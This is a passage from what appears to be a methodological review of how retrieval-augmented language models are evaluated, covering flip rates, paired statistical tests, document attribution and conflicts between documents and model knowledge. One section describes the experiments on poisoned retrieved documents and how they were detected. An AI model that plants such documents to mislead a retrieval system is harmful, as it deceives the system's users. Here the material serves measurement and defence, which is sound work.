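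The underlying effect is regression to the mean. Huang and Zhang (2026) observed it in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, where they replayed conversations with and without a user's objection to the model's answer. When the replayed conversation contained an answer that the model seldom gives, most models tended to go back to their usual answer almost regardless of what the user wrote. One model, haiku-4.5, changed up to 26% of its answers on some arithmetic problems with no objection. A researcher who selects answers that were correct on one run will likewise include some that the model seldom gives, and the model is likely to lose these on another run even if nothing else changes.

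### Two models, two sets of questions

Of the same 100 questions, GPT-4o could answer 74 and LLaMA 49, so between 23 and 49 were questions both could answer. GPT-4o's rate therefore includes at least 25 questions that LLaMA could not answer. If those questions are harder, GPT-4o may lose more of those answers for reasons unrelated to how it treats documents.

Suppose two models each lose 10% of the easy answers they know and 50% of the hard ones. The weaker model knows 40 easy answers and 10 hard ones, so it loses 9 of 50, or 18%. The stronger model knows 40 of each, so it loses 24 of 80, or 30%. The stronger model looks much more fragile, even though both models lose the same share of answers at each level of difficulty.

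Differences in certainty can skew the comparison in the opposite direction. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reordered the options in multiple-choice questions and found that more accurate models changed their answers much less often (rank correlation −0.95). The flips clustered among close calls, as in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, and did so even on questions that the model got wrong in every order. A weaker model with many close calls may therefore show a high flip rate under almost any edit.

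The choice of questions can also change the apparent size of an effect within one study. Akimitsu found that the irrelevant passage caused a drop of 12.6 points among all pairs of model and problem with a difficulty rating. The drop was 17.1 points after excluding pairs where the model never solved the clean version, and 21.4 points after excluding those where it solved the clean version less than half the time. Akimitsu keeps the full-sample figure as the headline result, since failing a hard problem is an ordinary outcome. The larger figures cover only problems that the model could solve at least some of the time. They may also be slightly too high, because Akimitsu used the same clean runs to select the pairs and to measure the drop, so some pairs will have passed the threshold by luck.

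### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it addresses | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count only questions that every model got right | Different question sets | Leaves fewer and easier questions, and one weak model shrinks the set for all |
| Rerun the unaltered prompt | Random sampling | Each extra run costs as much as the first |
| Make a harmless edit as a control | Sampling, and sensitivity to any edit | Someone must write the edits and check that they preserve the meaning |
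| Admit only questions answered correctly in several runs | Lucky guesses and close calls | Takes more runs and leaves a smaller, easier set |

Testing two models on a shared subset of questions makes their results comparable but doesn't remove any lucky guesses. Rerunning the original prompt gives a minimum estimate of random variation, but that estimate can be much too low.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) found that paraphrasing a medical question often affected models' answers about as much as a targeted edit did. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when the patient's gender was swapped in 919 exam vignettes, and 14.1% when one sentence was paraphrased instead, a statistically indistinguishable rate. A second experiment, on whether patients needed treatment, tested 24 combinations of edit, task and model. Fourteen showed a larger effect than repeated sampling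 of the same prompt would produce, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than that of a paraphrase.

The control has to be about the same size as the edit it is compared with. Yang, Levy and colleagues found that the flip rate on one task rose from 6% when a paraphrase changed 5% of the tokens to 14% when it changed 60%. For the bridge at Halvery, a suitable control for changing 1911 to 1921 would be an equally small edit to the same page, such as replacing one word with a synonym. Rewriting the whole page would overstate how many answers would have been lost anyway.

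A control can also fail by changing the meaning, which hides real effects. Yang, Levy and colleagues checked that their method could still detect a strong effect by swapping the patient's gender and asking whether the patient was male. The smaller of their two models changed 87% of its answers, 84 percentage points more than with a paraphrase.

Baseline flip rates differ a good deal between kinds of test. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026), edits to the question with zero strength on the paper's scale often flipped more than 20% of answers, while zero-strength edits to the chain of thought flipped almost none. A 25% flip rate could therefore be barely above the baseline for question edits but a large effect for chain-of-thought edits.

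In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 400 questions in various styles for a RAG system that answered questions about a person's email. Four neutral rewrites changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +0.3 points, whereas indirect phrasing lowered it by 3.2 points. This is good evidence that rewriting alone did little net harm, though some correct answers could have become wrong while a similar number of wrong answers became correct.

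A stricter entry rule works directly on lucky guesses. In the example with four options, requiring more correct runs has this effect:

| Correct runs required | Known answers | Lucky answers (expected) | Flip rate if guesses are redrawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 30 | 20.5% |
| 2 | 80 | 7.5 | 6.4% |
| 3 | 80 | 1.9 | 1.7% |

Two extra runs remove most of the problem if the model guesses independently each time. At low temperature, it may repeat the same lucky guess in every run and pass any rule that requires repeated correct answers. Pinhanez and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-instruct at temperature 0.3 was consistently wrong on 22% of questions, so consistency doesn't prove knowledge. Shuffling the options between runs would help, since a model that favours whichever option comes second would then pick different answers.

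For most purposes, the best single addition to a test is probably a harmless edit of the same size as the one being tested, because its flip rate already includes the effects of random sampling, redrawn guesses and much of the grading error. A stricter entry rule also helps when questions have few possible answers.

### Comparing the same questions twice

A control lets the researcher compare two outcomes for each question. In the invented test, the model answered 140 questions correctly at baseline, then got 42 of them wrong after the researcher put a false value into a document. Suppose it gets 14 of the 140 wrong after a harmless edit to the same documents.

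| | Kept after harmless edit | Lost after harmless edit | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept after false edit | 92 | 6 | 98 |
| Lost after false edit | 34 | 8 | 42 |
| Total | 126 | 14 | 140 |

The best estimate is that about 14 of the 42 losses, a third, would have happened anyway. Nobody can identify which 14, because only eight questions were lost both times and the losses due to chance would differ on another run.

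*McNemar's test* uses only the 40 questions on which the two edits had different outcomes, called discordant pairs. If the edits were equally harmful, either one would be equally likely to be the edit that flipped the answer in each pair. A split at least as uneven as 34 to 6 would then occur about once in 120,000 tries. The difference in flip rates is (34 − 6) ÷ 140, or 20 points, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 28.

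A *paired bootstrap* gets an interval by resampling the questions. A program draws 140 questions at random from the original 140, allowing repeats and keeping each question's two outcomes together, and computes the difference. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The method also works when each question has several runs. In their tests of email agents, Chen, Dutt and colleagues averaged the runs for each task before resampling. Treating three runs of one question as three separate questions would make the interval too narrow.

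McNemar's test is not valid for comparing answers before and after the false edit within the baseline-correct set, because every answer in that set was selected for being right beforehand. All the discordant pairs must therefore go from right to wrong, and six flips are enough for p = 0.03 even if all six are due to chance. A valid comparison needs either two conditions that are both run after the selection, such as a false edit and a harmless one, or the full set of questions, including those whose answers change from wrong to right.

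Yigit-Sert's clean and misleading conditions meet this requirement, but the published rates do not give the discordant pairs. GPT-4o lost 14 more answers with misleading passages than with clean ones. If no question went the other way (lost with clean passages and kept with misleading ones), p is about 0.0001. With ten such questions, p is 0.024 and the interval runs from about 4 to 34 points. With twenty, p is about 0.08. LLaMA lost seven more answers with misleading passages, so just two questions in the other direction would give p = 0.065. Yigit-Sert also ran Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's to more than two conditions, and found that accuracy differed across the four sets of passages (p = 0.004 for GPT-4o and 0.003 for LLaMA). This is decent evidence that the passages mattered, but it doesn't isolate the difference between clean and wholly misleading ones.

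Small numbers of discordant pairs also require the exact form of the test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, switches to it below 25 discordant pairs. With five or fewer, the test cannot reach p = 0.05 even if every pair favors the same side. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025), which compared two models under complete, incomplete and conflicting contexts, reports no p-value where there were fewer than five discordant pairs.

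Pairing does make better use of the questions available. Across 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that a standard formula for unpaired data asked for a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. The paired formula also shows how large a baseline-correct set should be. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the 5% level, when a share *d* of the questions is discordant, the number needed is about

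*N* = 7.85 × (*d* − δ²) ÷ δ²

If 30% of questions are discordant, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 228 questions that the model answered correctly at baseline, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 934. If the model answers only half of all questions correctly at baseline, the full question set has to be twice as large, or roughly 460 and 1,870 questions.

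## How much does the answer depend on one retrieved document?

The most direct way to test whether an answer depends on a document is to delete the document and ask again. For the bridge at Halvery, the researcher removes the page of town history from the prompt, keeps the newspaper article and the page about the ferry, and reruns the model. If the answer changes from 42 to "Not enough information", the model needed the page. If it stays at 42, the model could answer without the page, perhaps because it had learned the year in training or found it elsewhere.

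To turn this into a score, write *v*(*S*) for the quality of the answer when the prompt contains the set of documents *S*, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the *leave-one-out score* of document *i* as

leave-one-out score = *v*(all documents) − *v*(all documents except *i*)

For the town history, the score is 1 − 0 = 1. On a single question the score can only be 1, 0 or −1, and −1 means the model does better without the document. The average over many questions is the absolute drop in accuracy caused by removal.

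### Removal, replacement and duplication

In their CUE-R framework, Jain and Vedam compare removing a retrieved document, duplicating it, and replacing it with an unsupportive passage. Replacement keeps the prompt about as long as before.

For each question, Jain and Vedam gave the model the five passages that best matched the question's words. The prompt told it to use only these passages and to return an answer, a confidence between 0 and 1, the passages it had relied on and a one-sentence reason. They then picked a target passage, preferably one that the model said it had used and that the dataset lists as supporting the answer. If there was none, they chose any passage the model said it had used, or else the first supporting passage retrieved, or else the top-ranked passage. They reran the question with the target removed, with it replaced and with it duplicated, all at temperature zero.

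The table gives the share of correct answers. 2WikiMultihopQA, like HotpotQA, has questions that require facts from several documents.

| Target passage | Qwen-3 8B, HotpotQA (200 questions) | Qwen-3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA (100) | GPT-5.2, HotpotQA (100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 0.585 | 0.540 | 0.690 |
| Removed | 0.285 | 0.390 | 0.480 |
| Replaced | 0.270 | 0.370 | 0.490 |
| Duplicated | 0.585 | 0.510 | 0.670 |

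On HotpotQA, removing one retrieved document cut Qwen's correct answers from 117 to 57, so at least 51.3% of the answers that were originally correct became wrong. Qwen's accuracy fell by 0.300 (95% interval 0.225 to 0.375), and GPT-5.2's fell by 0.210 (95% interval 0.120 to 0.310).

These figures are for a passage that Jain and Vedam chose because it was likely to affect the answer. The average over all five passages would probably be much smaller.

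In a separate run on 200 HotpotQA questions, Qwen scored 0.580 with the usual passages and 0.220 with none. Removing one well-chosen passage therefore eliminated about five sixths of the gain from retrieval. The comparison is rough because Jain and Vedam instructed Qwen to answer from its own knowledge when it had no passages, but to use only the passages after a removal. When they removed a page about Brown County, Kansas, from a question about the county's population, the model answered "Unknown", though it might have been able to give the figure without the page. They ran the no-retrieval control only with Qwen, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.2's score fell less because it could answer more questions without the passages.

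Replacing the passage did about as much harm as removing it, with a difference of at most two points in each column. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from losing the passage, with little added by the shorter prompt or the irrelevant substitute. The type of substitute didn't affect accuracy either, as Qwen got 35 of 99 questions right whether the new passage was random, similar to the question or similar to the target. Jain and Vedam compare this 35.4% with the baseline of 58.5% on all 200 questions, but the 99 may be easier, since accuracy after replacement was only 27.0% on the full set.

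Jain and Vedam also wanted to detect changes that leave the answer alone. They combined three signals into a *trace divergence*:

divergence = 0.5 × *d* + 0.3 × (1 if the answer changed) + 0.2 × (change in confidence)

Here the divergence *d* compares the passages the model said it used before and after the change. It is 1 minus the share of all listed passages that appear on both lists. For Qwen on HotpotQA, *d* averaged 0.632 after removal, 0.637 after replacement and 0.074 after duplication.

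The large values result partly from how divergence is defined. If the model cited passages A and B, and the researcher removes A, the model can cite only B. That makes *d* 0.5 and the divergence at least 0.25, even if the answer and confidence stay the same. The small value after duplication, 0.074, is also hard to interpret. Jain and Vedam report it as significantly different from zero (p < 0.001), but divergence can never be negative, so any random change counts towards it. Rerunning the original prompt would have shown how much of the 0.074 is ordinary variation.

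They also measured *grounding*, the share of cited passages whose titles match the dataset's supporting pages, and *confidence error*, the gap between the model's stated confidence and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. After removal, Qwen's grounding fell from 0.823 to 0.392 and its confidence error rose from 0.422 to 0.639. Duplication raised Qwen's grounding slightly, to 0.845 (p = 0.039), but GPT-5.2 showed no such change.

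### What a second copy shows

The effect of duplicating a document is weak evidence of whether the model used it. Removing the passage lowered Qwen's accuracy by 30 points, but including it twice left accuracy unchanged at 0.585. Some answers still changed with the duplicate. The interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −0.025 to 0.025, which is consistent with about six questions changing, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right.

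Qwen could answer about a fifth of these questions from memory, which might have hidden some benefit from a second copy. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* by asking 1,900 questions about invented events. Without any documents, their four models got only 2% to 4% right. For each question, the researchers chose a document that gave GPT-4o enough information to answer, then gave the models one to five copies of it.

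| Documents in the prompt | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One document | 53.2% | 69.6% | 72.6% | 68.9% |
| Five copies of it | 52.5% | 66.3% | 72.1% | 68.2% |
| Five documents of different genres | 77.2% | 86.9% | 87.8% | 80.1% |

Five copies never helped, although the smallest model gained three to four points from two or three copies. Five paraphrases did little more. Documents of different genres, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia article, helped every model. Ross and colleagues attribute this to the variety itself. Their evidence is that accuracy still rose from 41.7% to 64.7% when they repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B on 252 questions for which no document contained the answer's wording.

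A simpler explanation is that every set of five documents included an encyclopedia article, which was easy to read. Llama-3.1-8B answered 84.6% of questions correctly from such an article alone, compared with 61.9% from a social media post. Gemma did slightly better with the encyclopedia article alone (82.4%) than with all five documents. Most of the gain could come from adding one clear document, although the questions in these comparisons were not identical.

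### Documents that overlap or depend on each other

Removing one document at a time can give a misleading picture when documents share information. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, point out that if two sources provide the same evidence, removing either may barely change the result. Suppose documents A and B both give the year the bridge opened, and the model needs only that year. Now suppose instead that A gives the opening year, B gives the year of the flood, and the model needs both. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the possible results are:

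| Documents in the prompt | Either is enough (redundancy) | Both are needed (joint necessity) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

When either document is enough for the model to answer correctly, both score zero, even though the model needs at least one of them. When the model needs both, each scores 1, so the scores add up to 2 for a single correct answer.

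This matters if an operator uses the scores to discard documents. In *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2025) keep only the documents whose removal would make performance worse, and train a second model to predict which those are. Applied strictly, that rule would discard both of two redundant documents, because removing either one alone leaves performance unchanged. Performance is less likely to stay exactly the same when it is measured on a finer scale than right or wrong.

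Jain and Vedam tested the effect of removing passages separately and together, using Qwen on 51 HotpotQA questions for which the retriever had found at least two supporting passages. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the words of an answer match the reference. Removing one passage lowered F1 by 0.205 on average, removing the other lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493. In seven of the 51 questions (13.7%), removing either passage alone did not lower F1, but removing both did. For one of these seven, which asked for the name of a book series, the model answered correctly when it had either of two articles but named a different series when it had neither. Removing only one article at a time would have suggested that the answer depended on neither.

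The table shows that removing one passage at a time understates dependence when passages are redundant. Jain and Vedam say this may happen when passages are jointly necessary, but if both passages were necessary, removing either one would lose the answer.

The average drops also make interaction look more common than it was. Removing both passages caused a drop that was, on average, only 0.046 larger than the worse of the two single removals, and in about four fifths of the questions it was no larger. The worse single removal must therefore have caused an average drop of 0.447. The averages for the separate passages are much lower because the important passage varied from question to question.

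Another approach is to look for the smallest group of documents whose removal changes the answer. RAGE, a tool that Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2024) present in *RAGE Against the Machine*, tries removing single documents first, then pairs, then larger groups. When two documents support an answer, RAGE would find the pair if either is enough on its own, and a single document if the answer needs both. The search can be slow, because ten documents form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. RAGE therefore starts with the groups that look most relevant and stops after a set number of tries.

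### Averaging over many subsets

The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, gives redundant documents some credit. Imagine adding the documents to an empty prompt one by one in random order and recording how much each addition changes *v*. A document's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

Shapley value of *i* = average of [*v*(earlier documents and *i*) − *v*(earlier documents)]

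Suppose the Halvery prompt contains the town history, a walking guide that also gives the opening year, and the newspaper article about the flood. The model needs the article and one of the other two. The article completes the evidence whenever it comes second or third, which happens in four of the six possible orders, so its value is 2/3. The town history completes the evidence only when the article comes first and the town history second, so its value is 1/6, and the same is true of the walking guide. Leave-one-out scores would be 1 for the article and 0 for each of the others.

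Documents' Shapley values add up to the difference in answer quality between having all the documents and having none. Patel and colleagues list three other properties that define these values. Documents with identical effects get equal values, a document that never affects quality gets zero, and if a researcher adds two measures of quality together, each document's values under them add too (additivity). These properties hold however the documents interact. Nematov and colleagues suggest that they generally fail in RAG because of such interactions, but additivity concerns adding measures of quality, not adding documents.

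The main limitation is that one number per document cannot describe an interaction. In the table above, A and B each have a Shapley value of ½ in both columns, so the values do not show whether the documents are redundant or jointly necessary. A researcher can tell the difference by calculating

interaction = *v*(A and B) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) + *v*(neither)

This is −1 for redundancy and +1 for joint necessity.

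Exact Shapley values also require a result for every subset of the documents, or 32 runs for five documents and 1,024 for ten. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes the calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents. Approximations either sample random orders or fit a simple model to a sample of subsets. Nematov and colleagues used 32, 64 or 100 runs for the approximations in their study of ten-document prompts. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses sampled Shapley values to shorten prompts, notes that leave-one-out is faster but less robust when several sentences provide the same support.

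Patel and colleagues avoid the reruns altogether. Their method, MaxShapley, has a language model split the answer into key points and score how well each document supports each point, then computes Shapley values from those scores. On MuSiQUE, another multi-document dataset, it selected nearly the same documents as human annotators (an overlap of 0.88 out of 1) and used 5.4% of the tokens that exact Shapley values required. However, it doesn't measure whether a document led the model to its answer, since the model may have answered from memory even when the document fully supports the answer.

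### Probability and similarity instead of right and wrong

A right-or-wrong score misses changes that are too small to flip the answer. Suppose the model gives "42" a probability of 0.90 with all the documents and 0.60 without the town history. The answer is the same, so the leave-one-out score is zero, but the answer's log-probability has fallen by ln(0.90 ÷ 0.60), or 0.41. Nematov and colleagues use a log-probability score, which takes the response the model gave with all its documents and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens when the prompt contains only some of those documents.

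This method works without knowing the right answer, and it measures what influenced the response even if the response is wrong. It requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. Because it is tied to one wording, a document can also appear influential when it only changed how the model phrased the same answer.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, combined answer probabilities with random subsets. Their method works as follows:

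1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences, and delete a random selection, with every subset equally likely.
2. Compute the probability *p* of the original response with what is left, and convert it to ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit.
3. Repeat, then fit a linear model that predicts this number from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight is its influence score.

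The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random deletions were enough, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the scores by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the log-probability of the response fell. They also tested whether the scores predicted the effects of new random deletions. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and text similarity on both tests. A linear model still cannot represent redundancy or joint necessity. Fitting one to the right-or-wrong results in the table above gives A and B a weight of ½ each in both columns, as Shapley values do.

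*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reduces the computation further by training a predictor once, on the effects of deletions and the model's attention weights, and then applying it to new examples.

Other scores compare the meaning of whole answers, which requires a reliable judge. Patel and colleagues found that one language model used as a judge gave two equivalent answers average scores of 0.3 and 1.0.

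### The Influence Score and poisoned documents

Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026), in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, base their Influence Score on how much a model's answers vary. They ask the same question several times, measure how similar the answers are in meaning, and compute an entropy *H*, which is low when the answers agree. The score is

Influence Score of *i* = *H*(with all documents) − *H*(with document *i* alone)

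The first term is the same for every document, so the ranking depends only on how consistently the model answers when given each document alone. A document that leads the model to give the same false answer each time therefore ranks high, even if the model doesn't give that answer when it sees the other documents. Two documents that are both needed to answer the question may both rank low, because the model has to guess when it has only one of them.

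Gerami and colleagues tested whether the score could identify a poisoned document. They replaced one of five documents with a false one, as in *PoisonedRAG*, and continued until they had 1,000 wrong answers from each of three datasets. The false document had the highest score of the five in 86% of the 3,000 cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. It was in the top two in 95% of cases and always in the top three.

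The 86% covers only questions that the model answered wrongly after the poisoning. It does not show that the false document caused the error, since the model may have been wrong beforehand. It also doesn't measure false alarms. Some document always has the highest score, so an operator investigating a wrong answer will have a document to suspect even if none was poisoned.

Gerami and colleagues also asked the models which document was the main source of their answer. Averaged over three models and three datasets, this method found the poisoned document 82% of the time, only about four percentage points less often than the Influence Score. The results contain at least one error. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the paper reports that the poisoned document ranked first in 87% of cases but in the top two in only 85%.

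A second experiment used the two highest-scoring documents to generate one answer and the remaining three to generate another. GPT-4 judged the answer from the top two closer to the original in 88% to 97% of cases. This is better evidence that the score works when nobody has planted a document, but it does not separate the influence of the two documents.

### Changing the number and order of documents

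A document's influence also depends on how many others surround it and where it stands. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested this with 1,500 questions and 11 models. They supplied 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 passages from Wikipedia, in the retriever's order, in reverse and shuffled. They used three measures:

| Measure | How it is calculated |
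| --- | --- |
| No-degradation rate | Share of runs with documents that score at least as well as the closed-book answer |
| Retrieval size robustness | Share of runs with 10 or more documents that score at least as well as every run with fewer documents (excluding closed-book) |
| Retrieval order robustness | Average of 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores across the three orders |

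Suppose a model answers a question correctly with every number of passages except 25. Its size robustness is 4/5, because only the run with 25 passages does worse than a smaller one. If the model is right in two of the three passage orders, σ is 0.471 and its order robustness is 0.06. The score is the same if it is right in one of the three, and 1 if the result never changes. An average of 0.90 therefore means that order changed whether the answer was right in about 11% of cases, assuming every answer is either right or wrong.

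All the models scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini exceeded 90%. But a question that a model always gets wrong counts as a perfect result each time, because there is no correct answer to lose. To convert a no-degradation rate into the share of correct closed-book answers that the model loses, divide the shortfall by its closed-book accuracy:

share lost = (1 − no-degradation rate) ÷ closed-book accuracy

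A model that answers 20% of questions correctly and then loses half of those correct answers still scores 90%, because it got worse on only 10% of all questions. Mistral Large got worse on about 14% of questions. If it had originally answered 60% correctly, it would have lost about 23% of its correct answers. Cao and colleagues say that larger models sometimes score lower than smaller ones because they have more correct answers to lose.

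The prompt's instructions to ignore the passages if they lacked the answer, and never to refuse, probably also raised the scores. In Yigit-Sert's test with clean passages, GPT-4o lost 28 correct answers out of 100 questions, equivalent to a no-degradation rate of only 72%. Many of those losses were probably hedged answers.

For most models, average accuracy rose with more passages, even though some answers went from right to wrong. Cao and colleagues estimate that Mistral Large and o3-mini would each gain about 12 points if documents never turned a correct closed-book answer into a wrong one. This is an upper limit, because it assumes someone can always pick the better of the closed-book answer and the answer given with documents. Cao and colleagues ran each condition only once, so some of the apparent losses may be random variation.

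The order of the passages had little effect on average accuracy, but the models other than GPT-4o and o3-mini did best in reverse order, with the most relevant passages closest to the question. Order can also change the answer to a single question. In a demonstration by Rorseth and colleagues, Llama 2 had to name the best of three tennis players from documents that ranked them by different statistics. It chose Roger Federer when a table of match wins came first, and Novak Djokovic when the same table came second.

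## When a document contradicts what the model knows, which does the answer follow?

Removing a document shows whether the model can answer without it, while a document that contradicts the model's parametric knowledge shows which of the two the answer follows. For the bridge at Halvery, the answer is 42 years from memory and 32 from the altered page.

### How researchers build a conflict

| Design | Change to the Halvery page | What it controls for |
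| --- | --- | --- |
| Swap one fact | 1911 becomes 1921 | Topic, wording and length, which stay the same |
| Shift the fact by degrees | 1911 becomes 1891, then 1871, and so on back to 1811 | How implausible the false value is |
| Replace every name and number | The town, the people and all the dates become fictitious | What the model learned about the subject in training |
| Fill one blank with several values | The year is 1902, then 1921, then 1934 | Answers from memory, which can match at most one value |

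In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) replaced dates with random ones and had a language model suggest a plausible wrong answer for everything else. They checked 200 of these replacements by hand and found that 19 had failed, mostly because of broken formatting.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) altered facts by varying degrees. They multiplied drug doses, sports records and figures from the news by ten different factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century. For names and places, a language model wrote slight, significant and comical variants. Bob Green, for example, could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

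### Prior bias and context bias

Wu and colleagues asked six models more than 1,200 questions, first closed-book and then with one document. They call the closed-book answer the *prior* and define two error rates:

- *Context bias* is the share of wrong answers among cases where the prior is right and the document is wrong.
- *Prior bias* is the share of wrong answers among cases where the document is right and the prior is wrong.

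Both rates leave out cases where both sources are right, because the answer would not show which one the model used. They also leave out cases where both are wrong, because neither choice would be correct. Using both rates prevents a model from scoring well by ignoring every document, since its context bias would be 0% but its prior bias would be 100%.

The table shows which source each model followed. These models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them.

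| Model | Only prior right: followed prior | Only prior right: followed document | Only prior right: neither | Only document right: followed document | Only document right: followed prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
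| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% | 4.1% |

When only the model's prior answer was right, GPT-4o followed the document in 60.8% of cases and Claude Opus in 31.3%. The formula for context bias, like Yigit-Sert's Parametric Override Rate, counts every wrong answer, whether or not it matches the document, which would raise GPT-4o's figure to 67.3%. A summary by Wu and colleagues gives context bias as 30.4% for GPT-4o and 15.7% for Claude Opus, half the rates in their table. The summary seems to divide by all cases, including an equal number in which only the document was right. GPT-4o's accuracy in the summary, 61.5%, fits this explanation because it is the average of 32.7% when only the prior answer was right and 90.3% when only the document was.

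The low rates of following the prior are less impressive than they look, because a wrong answer given without a document is often a guess. GPT-4o could answer only 8.8% of the news questions without a document, so news makes up about a third of the questions it got wrong that way and under 4% of those it got right. The two biases therefore measure its behaviour on quite different sets of questions.

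Models followed the document less often as the false value moved further from the truth. One question was when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee. The reference answer is 1976, and GPT-4o answered 1975 without a document. It accepted a document that gave 1965, but went back to 1975 when the document gave 1899 or 2053. When the document gave 1987, it answered 1977, which matched neither the document nor its original answer. The 60.8% rate therefore depends on the mix of small and large changes, and would probably be higher in a test with only small ones.

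Wu and colleagues also measured the model's confidence, as the probability it gave to its closed-book answer. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

Adding four more documents on similar topics made GPT-4o less likely to adopt the false value (38.3%, down from 58.2% with one document). But the extra documents also made Claude Opus less likely to follow a correct document (77.8% of cases, down from 90.1% when the correct document was alone).

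### Misleading documents and merely untidy ones

For *RAGStress*, Yang and colleagues turned 14,042 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, into short reference articles. Each article states the correct option and its letter. Claude 3 Haiku then wrote 12 altered versions of each article, covering four kinds of fault at three levels of severity (subtle, moderate and obvious):

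- **Factual corruption** names a wrong option as the correct one.
- **Contradiction** leaves the right answer in place and adds a claim that another option is correct.
- **Numeric typo** misprints a number in the right answer but keeps its letter.
- **Relevance poisoning** adds two or three off-topic sentences.

Five models answered the same 700 questions in each condition, with five retrieved articles in the prompt. The prompt did not warn them that documents might be wrong. This table averages accuracy over the three severities. For a single condition, the 95% margin of error is at most 3.7 points.

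| Articles in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.7% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Clean | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Factual corruption | 52.2% | 74.7% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| Contradiction | 51.0% | 89.2% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
| Numeric typo | 92.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
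| Relevance poisoning | 98.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Clean and altered mixed | 82.4% | 95.0% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 74.7% |

Accuracy with clean articles is so close to 100% that almost no wrong answers remain to be corrected. The drop in accuracy from that row is therefore nearly the same as the conditional flip rate, the share of initially right answers that become wrong. Yang and colleagues report that factual corruption and contradiction overturned 25–72% of the answers that were right with clean articles. That range cannot include Opus 4.6 under contradiction, because it lost at most 11% of those answers.

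Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly than Opus 4.6 without documents, but did far worse with corrupted ones. The accuracies in the table imply that, under factual corruption, Qwen3-32B lost somewhere between 64% and 84% of the answers it had got right without documents, while Opus 4.6 lost between 5% and 32%. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, but the ranges are too far apart for guessing to explain the difference.

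Sonnet 4 did no better under contradiction than under factual corruption, even though a contradictory article still contains the right answer. Opus 4.6 did 14.5 points better under contradiction.

The severity results from RAGStress do not match those from ClashEval. Obvious factual corruption did about as much harm as subtle corruption, differing by at most three points. Moderate contradictions hurt Sonnet 4 more (41.1% accuracy) than subtle ones (55.7%) or obvious ones (56.1%). One likely reason is that the two papers define severity differently. In ClashEval it is the distance from the true value, whereas in RAGStress it is an instruction to the model that writes the fault, and nobody checked whether people would find the obvious versions more obvious. The articles also name the answer's letter, so a model can copy it without considering whether the option is plausible.

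In the mixed condition, about 79% of the retrieved articles were altered, yet three of the five models still did better than with no documents. Numeric typos and off-topic sentences leave the correct letter in place, so probably only about half of the altered articles were misleading, which makes the result less surprising.

### Taking the model's knowledge away

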